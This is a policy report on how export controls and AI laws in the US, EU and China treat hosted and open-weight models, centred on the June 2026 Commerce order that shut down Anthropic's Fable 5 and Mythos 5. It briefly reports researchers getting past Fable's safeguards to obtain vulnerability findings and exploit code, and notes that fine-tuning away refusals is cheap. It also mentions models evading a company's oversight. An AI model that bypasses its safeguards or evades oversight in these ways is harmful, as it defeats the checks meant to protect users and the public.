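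Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, argued in April that distilled models' abilities may not hold up as companies get better at detecting and limiting distillation. That could be true of a developer's next model, which would need fresh answers from newer US models, but it does not apply to models that already exist. The agencies allege that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5, and Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) mentions one case of illicit distillation that involved a Fable or Mythos-class model. If the allegation is correct, some of Fable 5's abilities are now in a file that anyone can download, even though Fable 5's own weights never left Anthropic.

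## Export controls on files and on access

For 18 days in June 2026, the US government treated giving foreigners access to Claude Fable 5 as an export, even though Anthropic's customers use the model without receiving its weights. The Commerce Department told Anthropic to get a licence before any foreign national used Fable 5 or its less restricted counterpart, Mythos 5, and Anthropic switched both models off worldwide. The order relied on a law written mainly for goods, software and technical information, and several lawyers doubted that it covers a service that sends customers only answers.

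### What counts as an export

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the main US export controls on civilian products with possible military uses. Its rules, the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), cover goods, software and "technology", meaning information needed to develop, produce or use a product. According to BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, the rules apply to items inside the United States and to US-made items anywhere in the world, with some exceptions. Whether an exporter needs a licence depends on the item, the destination, the recipient and the intended use.

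Under BIS's *§ 734.13 Export*, the simplest kind of export is a shipment or transmission out of the United States. Anthropic would be exporting a weight file if it sent the file to a company in Germany, whether on a drive by mail or over the internet.

An export can also happen without anything crossing a border. If a company in California shows controlled technology to an engineer who is an Indian citizen, US law treats this as an export to India, known as a "deemed export". The rule does not apply if the engineer is also a US citizen or permanent resident. It covers technology and source code, the instructions that programmers write, but not object code, the version that a computer runs.

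A deemed export requires a "release". Under 15 C.F.R. § 734.15, a release happens when a foreign person inspects an item in a way that reveals technology or source code, or receives either in a spoken or written exchange.

### Why published material is exempt

Most technology and software falls outside the EAR once it is published. eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published* defines published material as material that has become available to the public "without restrictions upon its further dissemination". Material in a public library qualifies, as does material presented at a conference that anyone may attend. The exemption preserves free access to information, which the US Constitution protects, and spares officials from trying to withhold something that foreign readers can already get.

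A weight file that anyone can download fits this exemption well, but one with restricted access may not. Meta offered the first LLaMA only to approved researchers, so it had not published the file in this sense. The leak of its weights is a harder case, because anyone could then get the file without Meta's agreement.

BIS has made exceptions to its export rules for encryption. A printed book of encryption source code falls outside the rules, but the same code on a disk generally remains subject to them. BIS exempts publicly available encryption object code only if the matching source code meets certain conditions. BIS could try to write a similar exception for model weights, but would have to defend it against free-speech objections.

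### Why cloud computing fell outside the rules

In response to an enquiry, BIS (2009) decided that renting out computing capacity for customers to store data or run programs was not subject to the EAR, because the provider was not sending the customer any goods, software or technology. BIS later considered an online shop whose customers used applications in the cloud without downloading them. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) lists three such opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, all still on the BIS website. Companies have widely relied on them.

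The opinions also settled that when a customer uses a cloud service to send controlled material abroad, the customer, not the provider, is responsible as the exporter (DeButts, 2014).

A hosted AI model is similar because the customer receives only its output. But the 2009 enquiry concerned "pre-determined programs" that process the customer's own data. An AI model can write technical information that the customer never had, so Commerce could argue that the old opinions do not fully settle the question.

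### The 2025 control on weights

In January 2025, days before President Biden left office, BIS created an export control on model weights. Its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) covered "certain advanced closed-weight dual-use AI models" as well as chips. A new entry on the control list, ECCN 4E091, required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations to any country. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* explains that BIS chose training computation as a reasonable proxy for a model's performance.

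A common rule of thumb shows how high the threshold was:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters used per token × number of training tokens

For their filtering experiments, O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens. Training each model took about 2.3 × 10²² operations, roughly 1/4,400 of the threshold. Kimi K3 uses 104 billion parameters per token, so its training would have reached the threshold only at about 160 trillion tokens. If Moonshot had kept K3 closed and trained it on less data than that, such a control would not have covered it, despite its hacking ability. The threshold measured the computation used in training, which is only loosely related to what a model can do.

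The control did not apply to open-weight models. A developer would have needed licences to send its weights to 20 vetted researchers abroad, but not to post the same file publicly on Hugging Face. A rule like this penalises the cautious early steps of a staged release.

Commerce announced in May 2025 that it would abandon the framework, but accounts of its formal status differ. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* says BIS rescinded the rule that month. Mayer Brown, writing in June 2026, describes a policy of not enforcing it. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) says Commerce announced it "would rescind" the rule. All three would be roughly right if Commerce had stopped enforcing the rule but had not formally repealed it. Either way, developers can ignore ECCN 4E091 for now, but a later administration could revive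 it more easily if the text is still in force.

Three months after that announcement, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios suggested that the United States opposed export controls on open-weight models, according to Export Compliance Daily's *White House Official* (2025). So by the summer of 2025 the government was neither enforcing a control on closed weights nor planning one on open weights.

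### The June 2026 order

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. The two were the same model with different safeguards, as were the later 5.2 versions. Only a small group of partners could use Mythos, for defensive security work. Anyone who got past all of Fable's safeguards would in effect be using Mythos.

Researchers at Amazon soon found a way past some of them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that the researchers' prompts led Fable to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw. An administration official quoted in Axios' *Scoop* (2026) said that the government had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release. The official wanted the model locked down until the government had strengthened its own security, which might take a few weeks.

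The Commerce Department's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, according to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026). It required a licence before any foreign national anywhere, including those living in the United States, could use either model. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) adds that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary.

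BIS can immediately impose a licence requirement on a single company by sending it a private "is informed" letter. Just Security notes that Commerce has used such letters fairly regularly to stop chip companies from supplying particular customers in China. The letter to Anthropic covered every foreign person worldwide, including its own foreign employees, a breadth Just Security calls unprecedented.

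Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time. It verified the identity of only some of them, and even a passport would not always have been enough, because a Canadian passport holder may be a permanent resident of the United States. Within hours it had turned off both models for everyone, including Americans.

Rozenshtein quotes David Sacks as saying that the bypass enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". Anthropic replied that it exposed only routine defensive work. In the company's tests, several weaker models found the same flaws, including Kimi K2.7, from a family whose weights Moonshot publishes. Every model Anthropic tried, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5, could also write the exploit demonstration. Anthropic had an interest in this result, but anyone with Amazon's report could repeat the tests. If the result is right, the order denied foreigners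 help that they could have got by downloading a model.

Four members of Congress, two from each party, asked Lutnick in a letter of 18 June whether other public models, including open-weight ones, had the same capability, and whether Commerce had judged them all by the same standard. Rep. Liccardo's office published the letter as *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026).

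On 26 June Lutnick let some "trusted partners" use Mythos again. The exemption, quoted in Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*, also covered the partners' foreign employees. The same day, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a short list of partners, at the government's request and without an export order. The government could evidently get a similar restriction by asking, at least from a willing company.

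Commerce dropped the requirement for both models on 30 June, in a letter quoted in Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), and Fable returned the next day. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* links the decision to Anthropic's promises to give government testers early access to its most capable models and their safeguards, and to report significant jailbreaks quickly. Anthropic had also trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases but interrupts harmless programming more often. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, calls the outcome a "fragile truce".

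### Is an answer a release of technology?

The order could stand only if using a hosted model counts as an export of some kind. The relevant clauses fit unevenly:

| Clause | What it covers | A foreign user's conversation with Fable |
|---|---|---|
| Export, § 734.13(a)(1) | Sending an item out of the country | An answer may leave the country, but the model does not |
| Deemed export, § 734.13(a)(2) | Releasing technology or source code to a foreigner in the United States | Fits only if there is a release |
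| Release by inspection, § 734.15(a)(1) | Inspection that reveals technology or source code | The user sees neither the weights nor the code |
| Release by exchange, § 734.15(a)(2) | Spoken or written exchange of technology or source code | Fits if the answer itself contains controlled information |
| Access information, § 734.15(b) | Causing a release, for example with a password | A login opens the service but does not reveal the weights |

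The *Harvard Law Review* essay finds little support for the claim that the model is released through inspection, the most obvious way a release could occur. When BIS revised its definitions in 2016, it explained that briefly seeing an item is not necessarily a release, and that theoretical or potential access is not one either. Asking Fable a question does not reveal the weights that produced the answer.

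Commerce could reply that users can extract a model's abilities through distillation. The essay compares this with object code, which the deemed-export rule leaves out even though a skilled person can work backwards from it to something like the source code. If handing over object code is not a release despite that possibility, a conversation with a model should not count as a release just because distillation is possible.

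Weights are numbers that a computer runs and that people cannot usefully read, so they resemble object code. If they counted as object code, even giving a copy to a foreign employee in California would not be a deemed export. BIS avoided this problem in 2025 by listing weights as technology, which is what the "E" in 4E091 stands for. Rozenshtein and the *Harvard Law Review* essay both argue that weights are technology regardless of that listing. That is plausible, but it is not a settled rule without an enforced entry on the control list.

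Commerce's best argument is that a model's answer could contain information needed to build a controlled weapon. According to a separate Just Security article on model outputs, a detailed design for a missile guidance system is equally dangerous in a leaked document and in a chat window, so the law should treat both the same way. Rozenshtein agrees that the definition of technology arguably covers some outputs.

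But this argument supports a licence for particular answers, and the letter restricted two whole models. Most of what Fable writes for a foreign accountant or student has nothing to do with a controlled product. Mayer Brown points out that the letter named no product for which the models were necessary, although the definition of technology requires one. Answers that only repeat published information would also be exempt. Rozenshtein argues that to justify a ban on all foreign use, Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not reliably stop the dangerous answers, and the two sides disagreed about whether they could.

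The letter's other legal grounds have similar weaknesses. One is a rule that lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown accepts that Mythos's hacking abilities provide some factual basis for that worry. But the rule applies to particular countries, and the letter also covered civilians in other countries, such as Norway.

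Lutnick also cited a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. The four members of Congress read the same section as requiring an interagency and public-notice process, and asked whether Commerce had followed it.

The Remote Access Security Act, which the House passed in January 2026, is further evidence against the theory. It would give BIS authority over foreigners' remote access to controlled US technology, and Mayer Brown infers that legislators thought BIS did not already have this authority. The inference is not conclusive, because Congress sometimes legislates just to remove doubt, but it matches what BIS had told cloud companies since 2009.

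Together, the clauses give Commerce a reasonable case for controlling some of a hosted model's answers, but a weak case for treating all use of the model as an export of it.

Legion LegalTech, a US company that had built its platform on Fable and has employees in Canada, sued on 23 June. It asked a federal court in Washington to set the order aside (The Next Web, 2026), arguing that the order went beyond the Export Control Reform Act (MLex, *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US*, 2026). Commerce withdrew the requirement a week later, and no ruling appears to have been reported. Courts usually dismiss a case once the challenged order has been withdrawn, although they can continue if the government might easily repeat the action. Until a court rules or Congress acts, Commerce can send another such letter, and the company that receives it will have to decide whether to comply or risk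 the penalties.

### Timing and publication

The order worked within hours despite its doubtful legal basis, because Anthropic could stop every use of the models. If Anthropic had instead published Fable's weights on 9 June, people would have had three days to copy them by 12 June. The published file would also have been exempt from export controls, even though a weight file is much closer than hosted access to what export law was written for.

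Commerce might have been able to act before publication. A closed file inside the United States is subject to the EAR until its developer publishes it, so BIS could send the developer an "is informed" letter before then and argue that posting it for the whole world would be an export. The free-speech objection would be strongest here, because the government would be stopping a publication in advance. Officials would also need to know before the release what the model could do, so they would depend on early testing of the kind Anthropic promised in June.

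None of this would help with a model that a foreign company has published, such as Kimi K3. The EAR normally applies to everything inside the United States, which would include copies on American servers, but it exempts published software regardless of who wrote it.

A control on closed weights would affect far fewer people than the June order did, mainly foreign employees who work with the file. Rozenshtein warns that such a control could shut out some of the researchers who would have to fix a dangerous fault and, in the long run, make it hard for US companies to recruit abroad.

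The ease of stopping a service also has drawbacks. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that US allies lost cyber capabilities when the models became unavailable. Legion lost a product it had paid for because of a dispute it had no part in. A company that had built the same platform on a downloaded copy of Kimi would not have been affected. Customers who fear a sudden order from Washington therefore have a reason to prefer open weights, and many of the best open-weight models are Chinese.

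Clearer rules could reduce that fear while preserving the power to stop a dangerous service. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could publish technical thresholds under the control list's temporary category for items it has not yet classified. Developers would then know in advance which models needed a licence. Rozenshtein thinks Congress will have to create a framework with standards and a defined process if Washington wants to switch models on and off. He notes that only days before the letter arrived, Dario Amodei had called for a government power to block dangerous models, but with protections against arbitrary decisions.

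### Chips as a remaining point of control

Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still reduce the risks of published models, but only if they are applied at the right chokepoints.

Chips are an obvious candidate for export controls because training a leading model, or serving one to many customers, takes huge numbers of them. They are also physical goods, so customs officers can inspect them and nobody can copy them like files. But companies can use chips without importing them. Chinese developers have rented Nvidia chips in data centres outside China, which again raises the question of whether remote access is an export.

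A BIS rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for advanced AI chips used in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, the law firm Morrison Foerster explained that month. Because the rule applies to the chips, BIS does not have to claim that each customer's login is an export, as it in effect did with Fable.

The Business Times reported in November, citing unnamed sources, that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses this access entirely. Defenders would then have longer to prepare for each release, and US developers would face less competition. Lawfare has published a broader criticism of such policies, which calls it a fallacy that denying AI to rivals keeps the United States ahead.

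The rule has much less effect on models that people already have. Kimi K3.1 Pro, for example, had been available to download for 15 days when the rule took effect. A shortage of chips may limit how many customers Chinese companies can serve with it, but a hospital or a criminal group with its own servers can keep using its copy.

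## What triggers duties in AI laws

Publishing a weight file takes it outside most US export controls, but under AI laws publication can start a developer's duties. So can events such as training a very large model, using it internally, selling access to it or modifying somebody else's model. Whom lawmakers can hold responsible depends largely on which event they choose. Duties that begin with training apply even to a developer that never releases anything, while a developer that only publishes files is not covered if duties begin with offering a public service.

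### Models and systems in the EU

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 regulates models separately from AI systems. Recital 97, in the explanatory text before the Act's binding articles, says a model needs further components, such as a user interface, to become a system. Kimi K3's weights are a model, and a chatbot built on them is a system. A company that sells the chatbot can have duties for that product even if it didn't help train K3.

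The EU AI Act places its duties for general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks, on the "provider", roughly whoever develops a model, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under their own name, whether for payment or free of charge. According to recital 97, a model can be placed on the market through a software library, an API, a direct download or a physical copy. Publishing weights and selling access to a hosted model therefore trigger the same duties.

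Providers must document the model, give information to companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. If a model has "systemic risk", meaning it is capable enough to cause large-scale harm, Article 55 also requires its provider to test it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft and attack. The Act presumes systemic risk if training took more than 10²⁵ operations. By the rule of thumb used earlier for export controls, K3 would pass that threshold after about 16 trillion tokens of training.

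The rules for internal use are less clear. Recital 97 exempts a developer's own model if it is used only for internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. Under the same recital, models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant duties. But the binding articles place those duties on providers, and a company that never puts its model on the market may not count as a provider. One duty does start early, because Article 52 requires a provider to notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching the computing threshold, or of learning that it will.

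Developers of general-purpose models can show that they comply with the AI Act by following the EU's voluntary Code of Practice. Those who sign it agree to protect the weights of a systemic-risk model, even a retired one kept in storage, until they publish the weights or securely delete them. The Code exempts a model less capable than one already available for download, since a thief would gain little by stealing it. Özcan and colleagues note that, because developers cannot easily monitor open-weight models after release, the Code emphasises documentation, warnings to users and safeguards before release.

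### The open-source exemption

Article 53 exempts providers of some open-source models from the duties to document the model and inform companies that build on it. To qualify, a provider must publish the weights and information about the model's design and use, under a licence that lets anyone use, modify and distribute the model. Cooley points out that the provider must still have a copyright policy and publish the training summary.

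The EU requires less paperwork for small open-source models, but this exemption does not cover models with systemic risk. Developers of the largest models therefore have the same basic duties whether they host the models or publish them.

K3 would probably not qualify for the exemption even without that limit. In guidelines from July 2025, the Commission said that a licence is not free and open-source if some users must obtain a separate commercial licence. Moonshot requires larger companies that serve models as a business to obtain one. A developer can therefore let anyone download its weights and still not qualify.

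### When a modifier becomes a provider

Under the EU AI Act, someone who fine-tunes a published model can become the provider of a new one. The Act does not specify how much they must change. The Commission's guidelines suggest a threshold of one third of the computation used to train the original. If they cannot find out that figure and the original has systemic risk, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ operations. Someone training K3 further would reach it after about 5.3 trillion tokens.

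With a threshold this high, a clinic that adapts a model to its own notes avoids these duties. Hugging Face hosts well over a million models, and few of their makers could manage a regulatory file for each one. Recital 109 also limits a modifier's duties to the modification itself. The modifier could, for example, add information about new training data to the existing documents.

But computation is a poor measure of how much a modification changes a model's dangers. When O'Brien and colleagues tried to restore missing biological knowledge to their filtered models, they used only about 1/600 of the training computation set by the Commission's threshold. Removing a model's refusals can take even less, so a person could make a model much more dangerous without becoming its provider.

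The Act defines making a model available on the market as supplying it in the course of a commercial activity, even if free of charge. A hobbyist who uploads a modified model outside any business may not meet that definition, and so might fall outside the model rules even after a much larger modification.

The Commission could instead base duties on whether a modification removes safeguards or adds a dangerous ability. That would fit the risk better, but modifiers would have to test their models to find out whether they had any duties, and many would not know how.

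### What recall can mean

Article 93 lets the Commission require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. A provider that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The duties for models began on 2 August 2025, and the Commission's powers to enforce them began a year later. Providers that placed a model on the market before the duties began have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

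The Act defines "withdrawal" and "recall" for AI systems but not for models. Withdrawing a system means preventing further supply. Recalling one means trying to get it back from professional users, take it out of service or disable it. If the same meanings apply to models, Moonshot could withdraw K3 by deleting its official uploads, but a full recall would require reaching every copy, and Moonshot does not know who has them.

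Both definitions refer to measures that aim at a result, so a provider might comply without achieving it. The Commission could reasonably expect Moonshot to close its own service, remove its uploads, ask platforms to remove mirrors and warn the hosts and businesses it knows. Fining Moonshot for a copy kept by a stranger in another country would be harder to justify.

| Where the model is | What the provider can do after a recall order |
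|---|---|
| The provider's own service | Switch it off for everyone |
| The provider's official download page | Delete the files and prevent new downloads there |
| Another company's service | Ask the company to stop, and enforce the licence if it permits this |
| A locked file in a phone app | Disable it if the app must renew its key |
| A private drive | Publish a warning |

Article 79 gives national authorities a separate power to order a company to correct, withdraw or recall an AI system that presents a risk. If a European company offered a chatbot based on K3, an authority could act against the chatbot without Moonshot's help. This power does not solve the problem of private use either, because the Act's duties for users exclude people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes.

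A recall order would work best against businesses, because they have customers and property in the EU. For a weight file, the power to restrict a model before publication is more useful than a recall, but the Commission has to learn of the danger in time.

The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026) announces a US bill that would require developers of the most powerful AI systems to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut them down. A developer can do this for a model it hosts, but once it has published the weights, it can do so only for the copies it runs itself. If lawmakers applied the requirement to every copy, they would in effect forbid developers from publishing the weights of those models.

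California's legislature faced this problem with SB 1047, a broader AI safety bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. The bill's sponsors responded to open-weight developers by limiting the shutdown requirement to models and derivatives under the developer's control. The change made compliance possible, but developers still had no way to shut down copies of a published model that other people held.

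### California's definition of "deploy"

California enacted a narrower law the following year, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, which has been in force since January 2026. It defines a "frontier developer" as someone who has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, or has begun training one and intends to use that much computing power. The law imposes most of its duties on "large" frontier developers, whose annual revenue, including that of affiliates, exceeds $500 million.

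The computing threshold in California's SB 53 is ten times the EU's. If Moonshot trained K3 on between 16 trillion and 160 trillion tokens, EU law would presume that the model had systemic risk, while SB 53 would not cover it.

A large frontier developer must publish and follow a framework that explains how it handles catastrophic risks. The framework must cover internal use, including the possibility that a model evades the company's oversight. The developer must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of its assessments of risks from internal use, normally every three months. These duties apply even if the developer sells nothing to the public.

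Further duties begin when the developer deploys a model. SB 53 defines "deploy" as making a frontier model available to a third party "for use, modification, copying, or combination with other software". This covers both selling access through an API, which lets customers use the model, and publishing weights, which lets people copy and modify them. In either case, the developer must publish a report by the time it deploys a new model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. Large developers must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risks in the report.

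Giving a model to outsiders mainly so they can help develop or evaluate it does not count as deployment. A developer could therefore send weights to 20 safety testers without having to publish the report. Unlike the abandoned export control on weights, this rule does not penalise the early steps of a staged release.

### Unreleased and stolen weights

SB 53 requires the framework to describe how the developer protects "unreleased model weights" from unauthorised modification or transfer. Weights behind an API should count as unreleased, even though the developer has deployed the model. It is less clear whether the term covers weights shared through a restricted download, as with the first LLaMA.

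SB 53 requires developers to report "critical safety incidents." Under its clause on weights, a theft counts as one only if it results in death or bodily injury. Another clause covers catastrophic harm, but it requires more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. If criminals stole a closed model and used it to take $500 million from banks without injuring anyone, the developer might not have to report the theft as a critical safety incident.

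Requiring an injury before a report is due weakens a law meant to warn officials early. By the time a stolen model has injured someone, the thief may have shared it widely. Signatories to the EU's Code of Practice agree to report a serious security breach, including the theft of a systemic-risk model's weights, within five days of learning of it, whether or not anyone has been injured.

When an incident meets California's definition, the developer has 15 days to report it, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The duty begins when the developer discovers the incident, so officials learn much less about private copies than about a hosted service.

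### New York and Illinois

*Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the think tank American Enterprise Institute, groups SB 53 with laws in New York and Illinois that also cover transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The Paypers reported in November 2026 that developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue will have to publish frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours.

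The version of RAISE that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 went further, defining "deploy" to include a developer's own use of its model, except use necessary for training or testing. It also covered the theft or accidental release of weights if this showed an increased risk of critical harm, even before any harm occurred. Later amendments brought the law much closer to California's.

Illinois's SB 315 is similar and takes effect at the start of 2027. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, it was the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028. An auditor could check whether a developer protects unreleased weights as it promised in its framework. Such checks would matter for closed models, which the public cannot inspect, and for open-weight models in the months before publication.

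None of the three laws generally requires a state licence to publish weights. They mostly require developers to explain and follow their own safety plans, so a developer could disclose a serious risk and still release the weights. The developer might then be liable for harm under other laws. *Simple summary of AI safety laws* explains that penalties for breaking the AI laws are separate from damages under existing liability law.

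### Bills before Congress

Members of Congress have proposed stronger controls. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals, none of them law. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, establish evaluations of advanced models, let the government block dangerous ones, and leave stronger state laws in place.

Under the draft SAFE AI Act, government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before internal or external deployment. The Commerce Secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Because testing would come before internal use, the government could find a problem while the developer still held the only copies. The draft would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties.

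Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model (announcement carried by Targeted News Service, 3 December 2026). For model weights, prior approval would work better than a power to recall them later, because a developer that failed the review would still control the weights. But if the government tested a model as a hosted service and then approved its release in any form, the approval could be far too broad.

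*Congress moves at tech pace* reports that Representatives Obernolte and Trahan took the frontier-oversight part of an earlier 269-page draft, the Great American AI Act, and introduced it as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act. The July version required large developers to have frameworks covering weight security, internal use and deployment, and to undergo annual audits (Office of Rep. Trahan, *FRONTIER Act Section by Section*, 2026). According to Hashim and colleagues, Trahan's later revision sets no binding federal safety standards, although the government could still block dangerous models.

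The July version also improved on California's treatment of theft. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) classified unauthorised access to weights as a critical safety incident even if nobody was harmed. A developer would therefore have to warn officials about a stolen file while they might still be able to limit its spread. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* describes the same difference between the earlier federal draft and the state laws.

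Modification is harder for these bills to handle. According to *GAAIA Discussion Draft Section by Section*, from the Office of Rep. Trahan, the earlier draft defined both "material modification" and "substantial modification". Such definitions can require a developer to repeat its tests when it changes its own model, but they do not by themselves settle which duties apply when someone else changes it. The original developer could not safely publish weights if it had to approve or test every derivative, and most small projects could not comply if each modifier had the duties of a large developer.

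SB 1047 would have divided responsibility according to the scale of fine-tuning. A person who fine-tuned a covered model would have become the developer of a new one if the work used at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and cost more than $10 million. This rule would have protected ordinary modifiers but, like the EU threshold, would have missed changes that removed safeguards with little compute.

Dean W. Ball's draft statute treats anyone who fine-tunes a model as the developer of the resulting model. It also lists publishing weights and offering hosted inference as separate ways to distribute a model, which would let Congress attach different duties to each even when the weights are the same. Congress would still have to decide which duties a small developer who fine-tunes a model could realistically perform.

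### Objections to regulating release

Supporters of open weights have long argued that legislators should regulate use instead. *What policy makers need to know about AI* (2024) distinguishes releasing a model from deploying it in a product or service, and proposes regulating only deployment. It argues that limits on release would harm open-source developers but barely affect large companies that mainly sell access. SB 53 defines deployment more broadly, to include publishing weights, so the two sides can both use the word "deployment" and disagree about what a law covers.

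OpenAI's release of gpt-oss has since weakened the claim that release rules would not affect the large companies. The principle is still sensible for many risks. If a bank uses an open-weight model to reject loan applications unfairly, a regulator can act against the bank. The model's developer may not know about the decision or be able to correct it.

The argument is much weaker for a criminal using a model at home. The criminal may be impossible to find, and the developer's decision to publish the model may be the last point at which a known company can prevent access. Mishcon de Reya's *Examining Anthropic's proposals for regulating open AI models* argues that the case for special rules depends on how close the model is to the frontier of dangerous capabilities. A rule based on capability could exempt most releases while covering the few for which prevention matters most.

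The July industry letter predates the newest bills. According to Techdirt, OpenAI and Google signed it only after people pointed out that their names were missing. In October, Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* (2026) proposed a legal safe harbour that would protect open weights from some liability. This could encourage American alternatives to Chinese models, but it would also leave victims with fewer people to sue. Lawmakers could limit this problem by protecting only developers that had tested for serious dangers before publication.

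The SAFE AI Act's sponsors have answered the general objection to regulation more fully than the specific objection about open weights. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), Jacobs argues that companies should not police themselves, and Representative Celeste Maloy says they should do their homework before a model goes into wide use. The announcement does not mention open weights. Representative Don Beyer says the sponsors are still seeking comments on the text, so open-weight developers can still ask for a definition of responsibility that they can meet.

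The timetable may matter as much as the definition. Hashim and colleagues report that most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would start only after 18 months, although emergency orders would be available almost immediately. Open-weight models are only months behind closed ones, so developers could publish several more generations before routine testing began.

### China's rules for public services

China's 2023 Interim Measures for generative AI apply to services offered to the public within mainland China. They exclude organisations that develop or use the technology without offering such a service. Özcan and colleagues observe that the rules cover both open and closed models. Duties depend on how a company uses the model, so a company that runs a public chatbot on someone else's open weights has the same kind of duties as one that trained its own model.

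The rules count a company that offers generative AI through an API as a provider. Providers must act against illegal content and against users who break the law, such as by restricting or ending their access. Services that can influence public opinion or mobilise people must also undergo a security assessment and register their algorithms. A provider of a hosted service can do all of this. Publishing a weight file does not by itself give the developer these powers over later users, and it is unclear whether the rules treat publication as a service to the public.

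Chinese guidance addresses open-source communities more directly. TC260, the national standards committee behind the AI Safety Governance Framework, issued version 3.0 in September 2026. Tse and colleagues report that TC260 recommends closer cooperation between developers and open-source communities on disclosing risks, defining prohibited uses and clarifying who is responsible for security. This reflects the influence that hosting platforms and people who modify models have after release. But the guidance is a recommendation, whereas a public service that breaks the Interim Measures can face official penalties.

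Moonshot has binding duties when it offers Kimi to the Chinese public, and so does another Chinese company that uses Kimi's weights to offer the public a service. Those duties don't cover a person who downloads the model for private use, because that person offers no such service, and the guidance for open-source communities is only advice.

### One model under each law

A hypothetical American company with more than $500 million in annual revenue trains a model using 2 × 10²⁶ operations. It first uses the model internally, then sells API access in the US, the EU and China, and finally publishes the weights worldwide. A hobbyist cheaply fine-tunes the model and publishes the new version for free.

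| Law or proposal | Kept internal | Served through an API | Weights published | Fine-tuned and republished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Early notification if the company is a provider; other duties uncertain | Full systemic-risk duties | Same duties; no open-source exemption | Hobbyist probably has no model duties |
| California's SB 53 | Safety framework, weight security and risk summaries | Public report on the model as well | Same report; security duty for unreleased weights ends | Hobbyist is not a frontier developer |
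| New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, from 2027 | Safety frameworks, broadly as in California | Similar transparency duties | Similar transparency duties | Large-developer duties do not apply to the hobbyist |
| SAFE AI Act draft | Government tests before deployment | Tests before release, which the government can block | Blocking works before publication, not on private copies | Depends on who counts as the developer |
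| MONITOR Act bill | Approval requirement begins with release | Approval before release | Approval before release | Depends on who counts as the developer |
| Revised FRONTIER Act bill | No binding federal safety standards | Government can block a dangerous model | Blocking works only before copies spread | Depends on who counts as the developer |
| China's Interim Measures | Do not apply | Apply to a public service in China | Publication alone does not clearly count as a service | Apply if someone offers the new version as a public service |

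SB 53 does not cover the hobbyist. A frontier developer must personally have used, or intend to use, enough computing power to pass the law's threshold, and the hobbyist has used only a tiny fraction of that amount. The new version may still be a frontier model, because the law counts both the original training and later fine-tuning when it measures a model's computing power.

The original company's duties also do not automatically extend to the hobbyist's version. The company may have tested and documented its model carefully before the hobbyist removed its refusals. Requiring it to report on the modified version would be unreasonable unless it knew about the change and had some way to investigate. But if nobody else is required to test that version, a more dangerous model may get less scrutiny than the original.

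### Who is responsible for using a copy

Businesses that use an open-weight model take on work that a hosted provider might otherwise do. Cooley lists controlling access, monitoring use, fixing security flaws and complying with privacy law. These businesses may also lack the contractual right to compensation that some hosted providers offer. A hospital that runs the hobbyist's version therefore cannot assume that the original developer will pay if the model gives harmful advice.

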